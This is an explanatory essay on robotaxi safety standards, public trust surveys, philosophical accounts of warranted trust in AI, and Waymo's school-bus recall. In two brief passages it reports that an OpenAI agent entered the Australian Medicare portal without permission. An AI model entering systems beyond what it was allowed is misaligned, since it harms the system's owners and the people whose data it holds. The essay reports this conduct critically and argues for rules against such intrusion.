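Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a lawyer, object to treating a positive risk balance as sufficient, however good the human benchmark. They imagine self-driving cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. In a country with 1,000 road deaths a year, 200 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 500, but 400 of those killed would be pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 800 to 100, and the risk balance would be clearly positive. But the cars would mostly protect people inside vehicles while increasing the danger to pedestrians, who never chose to be near one.

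Risk can also shift between places. Of 74 reports by San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis getting in its way, 11 came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the busiest emergency services in the country. It can also shift when people change how they travel. Buses and trains are far safer than cars, so a robotaxi as safe as a human driver would still increase deaths if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus. The fair comparison is with whatever people would have used instead.

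Koopman and Widen's second objection is about conduct. Tesla once had to recall a driver-assistance system it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen think that even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall, people would still regard the risk as unreasonable, because the manufacturer had automated a violation of traffic law. If the car then hit a pedestrian it had not detected, the manufacturer could be liable for negligent driving. A human driver who did the same could hardly defend it by citing a good ten-year driving record.

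In San Francisco, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of where the person was and pulled over to the side of the road, dragging them along. Any careful driver would find out where an injured person was before moving the car, but an average would hide this bad conduct because one such event barely changes a fleet's injury rate.

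Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints. A positive risk balance could be one of them. Others might limit the risk to particular groups, or forbid certain behaviour regardless of the car's own risk estimate, such as staying in the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on. This approach also suits systems that have no useful average to be judged against. There is no human rate of breaking into government websites to compare with the OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal, and a low rate would not excuse the intrusion. A rule against entering other people's systems without permission makes more sense.

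Constraints can lead to more deaths, though. If a system cut annual road deaths from 1,000 to 500 but cyclists' deaths rose from 20 to 22, a strict rule that no group may be worse off would forbid it, and 500 more people would die each year to prevent two cyclists' deaths. If the groups are small enough, chance alone will make some group's figures worse. A more defensible rule would forbid a substantial increase in risk to any broad group of bystanders and require the company to fix smaller increases, though somebody would still have to decide what is substantial. Nolte and colleagues make a related criticism of Koopman and Widen's proposed definition of safety, which counts harm to society in general as a "loss". They agree that safety covers more than physical injury, but think the definition mostly moves the difficulty from defining "safety" to defining "loss".

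### The cost of waiting

Two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, built the model behind the estimate that delay could cost hundreds of thousands of lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the model's American futures in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
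| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Years until they cover 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though people take up the better cars faster. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and in the long term in all of them. One of the stricter policies they considered would have required cars to be 75% safer than the average driver, or four times as safe. On this model, meeting the demand that Liu and colleagues found in South Korea and China could therefore lead to a great many more deaths.

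The result depends on what the user puts in. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, make clear, the model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. Users supply those figures, along with the growth in travel and the future safety of ordinary cars. The conclusion also rests on the idea that cars improve faster by driving more miles among the public. And the example compares release in 2020 with a delay of 20 years. A regulator who wanted two more years of testing would cost far fewer lives. (Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time and had worked on Google's driverless cars. RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence on the work.)

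The most doubtful assumption is that anyone would know the cars were 10% safer when they went on sale. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to establish this before wide use. If cars that seemed 10% safer were in fact 10% more dangerous, releasing them early would at first increase deaths, and the model's gains would depend on how soon somebody noticed the error.

Liu and colleagues reply to RAND that early release may backfire. People judge a crash more harshly if a self-driving car caused it, and a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers would still have many crashes, which could put people off the cars for years. Shariff and colleagues add that people react especially badly when something supposed to protect them does the harm. In research they cite, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of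 causing harm itself, even though the second was safer overall. A robotaxi company may provoke the same reaction if it advertises its safety and one of its cars then runs someone over.

Kalra made much the same concession, saying that a major backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose a backlash would keep the cars off the road until after 2070, and so save nobody, and that waiting until 2040 carried no risk of one. Waiting would save 580,000 lives, which is 53% of the 1.1 million that early release would save without a backlash. Early release would therefore save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash was above 47%. If a backlash only delayed the cars until 2040, early release would lose little or nothing compared with waiting. Fear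 of rejection is thus a fairly weak reason for insisting on a factor of four or five, provided the cars really are safer from the start.

Events so far don't clearly support either side. General Motors closed Cruise's robotaxi business the year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, but Cruise had also admitted filing a false report that omitted the dragging, so people were not reacting only to a crash. Waymo kept expanding, so one company's failure did not halt the industry, though a less careful rival might have done more damage.

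Kalra thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Such a standard is easier to apply to robotaxis than RAND's example suggests, because that example was about cars that millions of people would buy. A robotaxi company controls its whole fleet and can start with a few dozen cars in one city, and a regulator can take them all off the road in a day. A city could reasonably admit a small fleet on good evidence that it drives at least as well as a careful human, and ask for stronger evidence before letting it grow, since a hidden fault in a larger fleet would injure more people. Limits on the risk to pedestrians and cyclists should apply from the first car because, unlike the passengers, they have not volunteered for the trial.

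## What surveys show about public trust and what changes it

Most people would rather not ride in a robotaxi, even where regulators have decided that robotaxis are safe enough to carry passengers. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 71% said "not too" or "not at all" comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

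Pollsters mostly ask about riding in self-driving cars, which people can refuse to do. For *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala also asked about sharing a street with the cars, which people can't refuse. Of the 8,567 US adults they surveyed in February and March 2026, 25% would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car and 22% would feel comfortable walking or cycling near one. People answered on a five-point scale, so the rest were not all uncomfortable. These results suggest that people are about as wary of being near the cars as of riding in them.

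### The same question since 2017

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, would trust it, or are unsure. In early 2017, about three-quarters were afraid, 19% would trust it and 4% were unsure, according to Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017). In January 2025, 61% were afraid, 13% would trust it and 26% were unsure, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Fear and trust both fell because far more drivers were unsure.

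Fear rose and fell several times in between, as Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Kelley Blue Book and Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported:

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | About 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
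| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

Some of the shift towards "unsure" may come from a change of method. Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* reports that AAA surveyed 1,014 adults by telephone in spring 2018. AAA later drew its samples from a standing panel, and people may find it easier to tick "unsure" on a form than to say it to an interviewer. The samples are also fairly small. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports a 2025 sample of 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so the five-point fall in fear since 2024 may be chance, but the 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be chance.

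J.D. Power, a consumer research company, scores people's readiness for self-driving vehicles out of 100. The score fell five points between 2021 and 2023, to 37, according to J.D. Power (2023). It rose back to 39 in 2024, according to Autobody News' *Consumer Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Low*, and was still 39 in 2026, according to Pavlov's *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*. The 2024 survey covered 3,000 vehicle owners, according to J.D. Power's *Mobility Confidence Index Study*, so it left out many of the people most likely to need a taxi.

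*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) suggests that Americans may be warming to the cars. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo declined during 2026 while their willingness to consider using it grew. Trust and reliance are different, so they can move in opposite directions, just as many people use an airline they dislike.

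### People who have ridden in one

People who have taken a robotaxi are much more comfortable with robotaxis than people who have not. J.D. Power (2024), Pew (2026), and Batur and Pendyala (2026) all found this.

| Survey | Answer | Have ridden | Have not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
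| J.D. Power, 2024 | Confident about riding | 76% | 20% |

People who already like the idea of self-driving cars are the first to book a ride, so greater trust among riders doesn't prove that riding wins people over. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3% of those with some college or an associate degree. Young adults, men and richer people were also more likely to have ridden, and all these groups were more comfortable with the cars in general.

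Self-selection could even explain the entire gap. If riding changed nobody's mind, the 25% of Americans who would feel comfortable were comfortable all along. Batur and Pendyala's figures would then imply that about 20% of these people had taken a ride, compared with under 3% of everyone else. Comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as others to try a robotaxi. That difference is large but not absurd, since graduate education alone is associated with a sixfold difference. Self-selection and the experience of riding probably both contribute, but a single survey cannot show how much each does.

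J.D. Power found that 34% of people who lived near robotaxis but had never used one were confident about riding, 14 points more than non-riders in general. Few of them would have moved to their city because of robotaxis, so the comparison helps show how seeing the cars every day affects trust. It might even understate the effect, because it leaves out the keenest residents, who had already taken a ride. But companies launched first in places such as San Francisco, where people may have been more open to new technology anyway. Trust can also stay low where robotaxis operate. Waymo operates in Los Angeles, yet *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents had recently used a driverless ride service and that most were sceptical of its safety.

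A better test would be to offer free rides by lottery and survey both winners and losers before and after. The rides might not have the effect the company wants. In Britain's 2018 dialogue, riding in pods made driverless roads seem further off to some participants.

Even if a ride makes people more comfortable, they learn little from it about the risk of a serious crash. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 million miles, and a passenger who takes a hundred five-mile trips covers only 500 miles. The passenger learns useful things about how the car behaves at junctions and whether it arrives on time, but a car several times as deadly as a human driver would almost certainly have given the same hundred pleasant rides.

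### Crashes, explanations and safety figures

AAA surveyed drivers a few months before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, and again soon afterwards. The share who were afraid of autonomous vehicles rose from 63% to 73%. Uber's was not the only crash in the news. Hawkins mentions several, two of them fatal. The share was still above 70% a year later, according to Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019).

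That looks like a lasting effect of about ten points, but the same series had fallen by about 12 points during 2017, and it later rose by 13 between 2022 and 2023 without a crash as notorious as Uber's. Fear also didn't visibly rise after the next notorious incident, the Cruise dragging in October 2023. AAA's first survey after it found 66% of drivers afraid, compared with 68% the year before, perhaps because people who were already frightened had little room to become more so. The 2018 crashes probably did increase fear, but ten points is a rough estimate from one occasion and not a sound basis for predicting the effect of another crash.

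Explanations can help, depending on what they explain. In a driving-simulator experiment that Jeamin Koo and colleagues published in 2015, a car sometimes braked by itself. Drivers preferred messages that gave the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, and drove better with them than with messages that only described what the car was doing. General knowledge of the technology seems to do less. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that 58% of Americans surveyed could correctly identify full automation, up from 43% in 2024, but that their confidence had stalled. Such knowledge need not raise confidence, because someone who learns that a car has no driver has learned nothing about whether it is safe, and may have become more worried.

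Safety figures are more relevant, and the Korean students who imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as a human driver did find that figure reassuring. But it came from a university researcher, whom they had little reason to doubt. A city's residents might well doubt the same figure if it came from the company that owns the cars, as participants in the British workshops on safety principles said they would.

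Being consulted might also raise trust. Three in four of Batur and Pendyala's respondents thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and those who had ridden in a self-driving car wanted this about as much as those who had not. But the survey did not follow anyone through a consultation. A citizens' jury would be a fairly good test, because its organisers could also question a second random group that they did not invite. They would need to separate the effect of being heard from the effect of hearing the evidence, and to accept that jurors who heard unfavourable evidence about the system ought to trust it less.

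### Fellow passengers in a Swedish suburb

All these surveys treat trust as a relation between a person and a car. Raats, Lund and Brodersen (2024), in *Trust in autonomous vehicles*, started instead with people's daily lives. They held seven online workshops with 22 people aged 15 to 75 from a semi-rural area of Gothenburg, in groups of friends, neighbours and teammates. Participants described how they got around, then imagined sharing a small self-driving pod and marked on a map where it could pick them up and where it might have trouble driving.

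Participants paid much more attention to the other people in the pod than to its driving. One participant, asked to think of risks, pictured being stuck in a small pod with a stranger who smelled of alcohol or tried to touch them. Teenagers said they sat near the driver on a bus because the driver could hear what a stranger was saying to them and throw the stranger off. A pod has no driver to do this and no other seat to move to. Others thought a pod might be safer than a bus, whose driver could be drunk or asleep. Several said they would trust a pod more once people they knew had used it.

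Participants' remedies mostly concerned how the service would be run. They wanted to be able to speak to a person, and they wanted someone to come if the pod broke down. Some wanted passengers to identify themselves, or a pod reserved on certain days for children going to floorball or scouts. One parent expected cameras, as on a tram, but wanted whoever ran the service to routinely delete the recordings unless the police obtained an order to see them. Improving the pod's driving wouldn't meet that request, because the parent would have to trust the service to delete the recordings and the police to follow the rules.

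In many of the workshops, participants became more willing to put aside some of their worries once they saw a use for the pod in their own lives. Parents could work longer if they didn't have to drive children to activities, and older neighbours could get out in the snow. This makes sense, since few people accept a risk for no benefit, but it also means that people can become more willing to ride without learning anything about safety.

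The study's 22 participants mostly knew one another and cannot represent Sweden, and none of them rode in a pod. The researchers also asked about sharing, so strangers were likely to come up. Their main finding matches the American survey, in which 25% of people would feel comfortable riding alone and 16% would feel comfortable riding with strangers. Strangers are less of a concern in a robotaxi that carries one passenger at a time, but getting help when something goes wrong is still just as important.

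### What Germans want from legal AI

People may also object to a system that works perfectly. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025. Respondents read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each consult an AI tool about their rights, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI tool handles the case without a human judge. Respondents then listed, in their own words, the risks and benefits of using AI for legal advice and for settling the dispute.

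Errors were the most common worry about using AI both to settle disputes and to give advice. The lack of a human element, such as empathy or a judge's experience of similar cases, came second for disputes and third for advice, after doubts about whether the AI would know the applicable law. Some respondents feared that one side could manipulate the AI with a false or one-sided account, or that people who were good with such tools would gain an advantage. Others saw AI as harder to corrupt than a judge, and as a way for people who can't afford a lawyer to get help. Several would accept AI if a lawyer checked its work or if, as one put it, "it is ultimately the judge who must decide".

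On average, people leaned slightly towards thinking that the benefits outweighed the risks, at 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 for both uses. Those who thought AI was fair were more favourable. Unlike experience of robotaxis, how often people used generative AI made no significant difference, though writing an email with a chatbot is very different from letting one settle a dispute. Nor did trust in the German legal system. Together, the factors that Kieslich and colleagues measured, including age, education and politics, explained only about 11% of the variation in ratings, so developers would struggle to predict from someone's background what they would accept.

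A more accurate AI would address the most common complaint but not several others. A tenant who wants a person to listen won't be satisfied by fewer errors, and one who can't explain the problem clearly to a machine may lose even if it applies the law correctly. Kieslich and colleagues think that, for now, such tools should be offered alongside the existing ways of getting advice or settling a dispute, not instead of them. That would leave people a choice only if both sides in a dispute had to agree to use the AI.

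### How officials can use a poll

A poll is most useful to officials when it shows what people would want before they accepted a system. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. A legislature can act on those demands, but it can do little if it knows only that 61% of drivers are afraid. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners felt uncomfortable but tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Many may therefore be waiting for evidence, and a mayor who took their discomfort as permanent opposition could be misreading them.

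Polls are almost no help in judging whether self-driving cars are safe. The share of people in AAA's survey who said they were afraid of self-driving cars rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, but there is no sign that the cars became so much more dangerous in a year. High trust would be no better evidence of safety, since a company could raise it with free rides and advertising without changing the software.

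Low trust may be sensible, because most Americans have never been in a robotaxi and cannot inspect one, and much of what they hear about the cars comes from the companies or from news of a crash. The quarter of drivers who told AAA that they were unsure probably gave the best answer they could. Officials who want drivers to be more certain could start by publishing independent safety figures for their city, including injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, though some people may reasonably stay afraid after reading them.

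## When trust in an autonomous system is warranted

A poll can measure how many people trust robotaxis, but not whether their trust is warranted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to judge this. The paper is mainly about people who use an AI system, such as a loan officer who relies on a computer's credit scores, but most of its account also applies to bystanders.

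When a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arms, drivers must stop and stay stopped because children may be crossing. A parent in Austin, Texas, whose child catches the bus on a street where robotaxis drive would like to know whether the robotaxis will do the same.

### Vulnerability, anticipation and a contract

On this account, trust requires vulnerability. The parent must regard some outcome as bad and believe that it could happen. A parent who was certain that the cars would always stop would see no risk, and so would not be trusting them. Jacovi and colleagues therefore object to experiments that ask people whether they trust a program with a trivial task, since nobody loses anything if it makes a mistake. The parent must also accept the vulnerability, for instance by letting the child cross alone. This condition fits users better than bystanders, who are exposed to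 the risk whether they accept it or not.

The purpose of trust is to anticipate behaviour, so that the parent can plan around what the car will do. Jacovi and colleagues call the expected behaviour a contract, though it need not be signed or even stated. The parent's contract might be that a robotaxi stays stopped for a school bus until the lights stop flashing and the arms fold back. The contract also needs a context, such as Austin's streets on a clear school morning, because a system that does well in familiar conditions may do badly in rare ones. One person can hold several expectations of the same machine. Robert Hoffman, a researcher whom they quote, trusted a word processor with simple documents, was confident that it would crash on long ones, and became wary after every upgrade. A pollster who asks people whether they trust robotaxis, without saying what for, is combining answers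 about many different contracts.

A system is trustworthy only for a particular contract, and only if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted only if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it, so that changing the ability would change the trust. Distrust is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it.

### The robotaxi and the school bus

Waymo's cars broke this contract by moving on while a school bus's lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025 that went out widely in mid-September. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software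 then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and moved the car on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, and no collisions. It updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

A parent might have trusted or distrusted the cars before the fault appeared or after it, which gives four combinations:

| | The parent trusts the car to stay stopped | The parent distrusts it |
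|---|---|---|
| The car stays stopped | Trust matches the car. The child crosses alone and the car waits. | Too little trust. The parent walks the child across every morning for no reason. |
| The car may drive on | Too much trust. The child crosses alone, in danger. | Distrust matches the car. The parent walks the child across, and needs to. |

The table shows whether the parent's trust is correct, but whether it is warranted depends on where it came from. Suppose the parent trusts the cars because they look clean and modern and the company's advertisements are reassuring. In early August this trust was correct, since by Waymo's account the fault had not yet appeared. In late September the parent had the same trust for the same reasons, and it was wrong. The trust was unwarranted even in August, when it was correct by luck, because the parent's reasons had no connection with how the cars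 behaved around school buses. If Waymo had never released the faulty software, the parent might have gone on being right for years.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a program with an attractive interface. A company with a large budget tends to produce both a good interface and an accurate program, so users who judge by the interface will often be right. But they would keep trusting the program if its accuracy fell. Distrust can also be correct by luck. A parent who dislikes everything Google makes was right to worry in late September, though they had been just as worried in August.

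A parent who followed the news would have done better, though not immediately. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after seeing a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* would call the parent's trust before the story came out "justified", because it came from good evidence, but not "well-grounded", because the cars were not trustworthy. The causal definition doesn't specify how quickly trust must respond to a change in the system, which matters when a company can alter a whole fleet in a few days.

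### Testing whether trust is warranted

The definition suggests an experiment, which Jacovi and colleagues set out in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust in an autonomous system changes when its behavior changes, the more of that trust was warranted. Researchers could test parents' trust in autonomous cars around school buses using a closed track and an empty bus. Suppose parents who watch cars with sound software rate their trust at 8 out of 10, while similar parents who watch cars with the 2025 fault rate it at 3. Most of the parents' trust then depends on what the cars do. If both groups answered 8, their trust would have to come from something else.

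The researchers could not tell the parents about the fault, because they would then be measuring the effect of the announcement. They would also have to be careful about how much the parents saw. Someone who watches the cars encounter a bus twenty times on a track may judge the cars well, but might see this only once a year at home. Their trust could therefore be warranted on the track but not on the street.

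With its faulty release, Waymo in effect ran the second step of this experiment on whole cities by accident. Nobody seems to have surveyed parents before and after the release, so we don't know how much of their trust was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that methods for checking whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped. They cite an experiment by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists with some mathematical understanding of the models developed unwarranted trust.

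### Observed reasoning and observed behaviour

According to Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust has two sources. One, which they call intrinsic, is the system's reasoning. The person must understand how the system reaches its decisions, and those decisions must fit the person's idea of good reasoning, much as patients trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Somebody who can't read a tumour scan would learn little from seeing how a program reads one. But any parent can see the mistake described in Waymo's recall notice, where the software took a bus flashing its lights to be waiting for the car to get out of its way, and their distrust would be warranted. However, the explanation became available only after Waymo's engineers had investigated a rise in violations and changed the software.

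Reasoning that looks good may not be enough either. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes a morning in Austin in January 2026, two months after the fix. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A parent who had seen the car stop and ask for help would have been impressed, with good reason. But the mistake was a person's, so the parent needs to trust the whole service, including its staff. (Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which says little for the human benchmark on that street.)

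Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, raise two more problems with explanations. A complex model often needs a second program to explain it. That program may be biased or leave something out, so somebody has to check it, perhaps with a third program. Even an accurate account of how a program reached an answer does not establish that the answer is right.

The other source of trust is the system's behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust, and it resembles trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, a record of the system at work or a test designed for one contract. In each case, the person is trusting the evaluation, so it has to cover the conditions in which they will depend on the system. A system that cannot keep the contract should fail the evaluation. NHTSA notes that Waymo's cars had driven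 100 million miles by July 2025. Those miles were useful evidence about many contracts, but they all came before the faulty release, and presumably few involved a stopped school bus.

### Calibrated and well-placed trust

Since the 1980s, engineers have studied whether people's trust in machines matches what the machines can do, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). People using computer-based decision aids then sometimes followed advice that was clearly wrong. Others ignored good information from control systems, which contributed to accidents. This work led to the idea of calibrated trust. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019), a study of automated driving, defines it as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do, and credits the idea to a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir.

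Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish two mistakes people make with automation. They misuse it when they rely on it inappropriately, and disuse it when they reject what it can do. Lee and See argue that trust matters because it guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. Their model also includes resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If parents trusted a car that stops for nine school buses in ten as much as one that stops for 999 in 1,000, their trust would have poor resolution, since the first car fails a hundred times as often.

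Trust can be well calibrated and still be unwarranted. The parent who believed the advertisements had roughly the right level of trust in early August, but it would no longer have fit the system after the next software release. Trust is calibrated if it fits the system as it is now, but it is warranted only if it would also keep fitting if the system changed.

Speaking about public life in general, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since 2002 that the aim should not simply be more trust, but well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the untrustworthy. Those who want trust should first be trustworthy and then give others evidence of it that they can judge. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) also cites O'Neill for the idea that in good cases trust matches trustworthiness. By O'Neill's standard, an honest information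 campaign in Austin in October 2025 should have lowered parents' trust in how the cars behaved around school buses.

Jacovi and colleagues agree that distrust is useful when it is warranted. No system will meet every contract, but people who know which ones it fails to meet can still use it for the rest. For example, a city might reasonably allow robotaxis at night but keep them away from schools in the morning.

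### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think that all this talk of trusting cars and programs misuses the word. Their argument starts from Annette Baier's observation that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by it. The argument runs:

1. Trust is reliance plus something more, such as the belief that the other party has goodwill towards you or can owe you something.
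2. A machine has no goodwill and cannot owe anybody anything.
3. So people can rely on a machine, but they cannot trust it.

Durán and Pozzi report several versions of the argument that machines can be relied on but not trusted. Mark Ryan concludes that we should speak of "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Machines could be trusted if trust meant only calculating that the other party will probably perform, but Ryan thinks that is just reliance. Joanna Bryson worries that companies will escape responsibility by blaming the supposed character of their software.

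The first premise is the weakest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill. Jacovi and colleagues reply that people attribute intentions to AI systems, so "reliance" does not describe their attitude. That may be true of how people feel, but such feelings can be mistaken, as when someone feels betrayed by a car. Donati, in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, argues that dealings with autonomous agents are morally more complex than relying on an object, but that "genuine" trust does not describe them either.

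Simion and Kelp keep the distinction between trust and reliance but drop the psychological requirements. They consider something trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to meet its obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its function. A knife is supposed to cut, partly because its designer intended it to and partly because knives have cut well in the past, which is why people still make them. If the design conflicts with this history of success, the history determines the obligation. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detecting program whose design leaves it unable to recognise even the simplest tumours. It works as its designer planned, but it isn't trustworthy, because such programs exist to find tumours.

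This explains how a machine could be untrustworthy without having bad intentions, but it works less well for bystanders. A product usually survives because it benefits its customers, so a robotaxi company could prosper by serving its passengers well while its cars endangered children at bus stops. Simion and Kelp say that AI should be safe and just insofar as this is part of the functioning that explains its continued existence. They could answer that safety towards bystanders is part of that functioning, since regulators take dangerous cars off the road. But the obligation would then be weakest where regulation was weakest, which is where bystanders would most need it. Similarly, a landmine that never fails to explode fully meets the obligations of its function, but civilians should still not want to be near it.

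Durán and Pozzi argue that researchers should settle whether a system is reliable before asking whether anyone can trust it in a moral sense. They find the sceptics' arguments convincing and think the replies leave problems unresolved, but they do not decide what, if anything, trust in a machine would add to reliance. They favour computational reliabilism, which accepts that nobody can fully see inside a complex program. Researchers using this approach assess a program's reliability by its technical performance, the scientific practice behind it and whether its results survive debate among specialists.

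They admit that this approach has limits. A system can be reliable overall and still make one terrible mistake, and researchers may have only a few indicators and give them too much weight. The formal definition also requires good results only "more often than not", a standard meant for scientific results and far too low for a car approaching a school bus. Reliability is also not always enough to justify using a system. Durán and Pozzi discuss a program that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95% accuracy. Even if the figure was right, a judge who sentenced people based on their facial features would be violating their rights.

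The dispute over trust and reliance makes no practical difference while a child is waiting to cross, because everyone wants to know whether the car will stop, but it matters more once something has gone wrong. In late 2025, Waymo received a letter listing 19 incidents with school buses in Austin, along with a request to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so. Waymo replied publicly that its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Because the company made that decision rather than a car, parents who had believed that Waymo would put children first could reasonably feel let down by it, while those who had only relied on the cars to stop could be disappointed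 but not let down in that sense.

The sceptics are therefore right about where to direct a complaint, even if they are too strict about the word "trust". Parents also need different evidence about a company than about a car, because a braking test cannot show whether managers report faults honestly. Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust does not cover trust in a developer, which they treat as trust between people. This is a large gap, since many people who trust a robotaxi are probably trusting the company that runs it.

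### What a bystander can find out

Parents can almost never run the causal test, because they cannot change a robotaxi's software, do not know when the company has changed it, and rarely see a robotaxi encounter a school bus. Parents in Austin were unusually lucky because the school buses had cameras that recorded vehicles driving past the stop arms, but no such camera records a robotaxi that passes too close to a cyclist.

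Even with the cameras, the matter is unsettled. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Later changes may have solved the problem, or some violations may have gone unrecorded. Unlike a parent, the regulator can demand the company's data to find out which.

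Bystanders to other systems usually know less. The Australian government did not learn that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal until OpenAI disclosed it, and civilians in a war zone cannot ask what target profile a weapon uses. For most bystanders, trust is warranted only if someone else can check the system and would tell them if it got worse.

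## What testing and road records can prove

How often a robotaxi kills people matters most to the public, but it is the hardest thing to learn from the car's driving record. Deaths are so rare per mile, even with human drivers, that a fleet can drive a very long way without one and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. Injuries are much more common, and there is now good evidence on them for one company.

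### No deaths in n miles

In 2016 two RAND researchers, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The simplest case is a fleet that has never killed anyone:

1. Suppose the cars have the same small chance, F, of killing someone in every mile.
2. Their chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn).
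3. Find the value of F at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke, by setting e^(−Fn) = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives Fn = 3.0, so F = 3/n.

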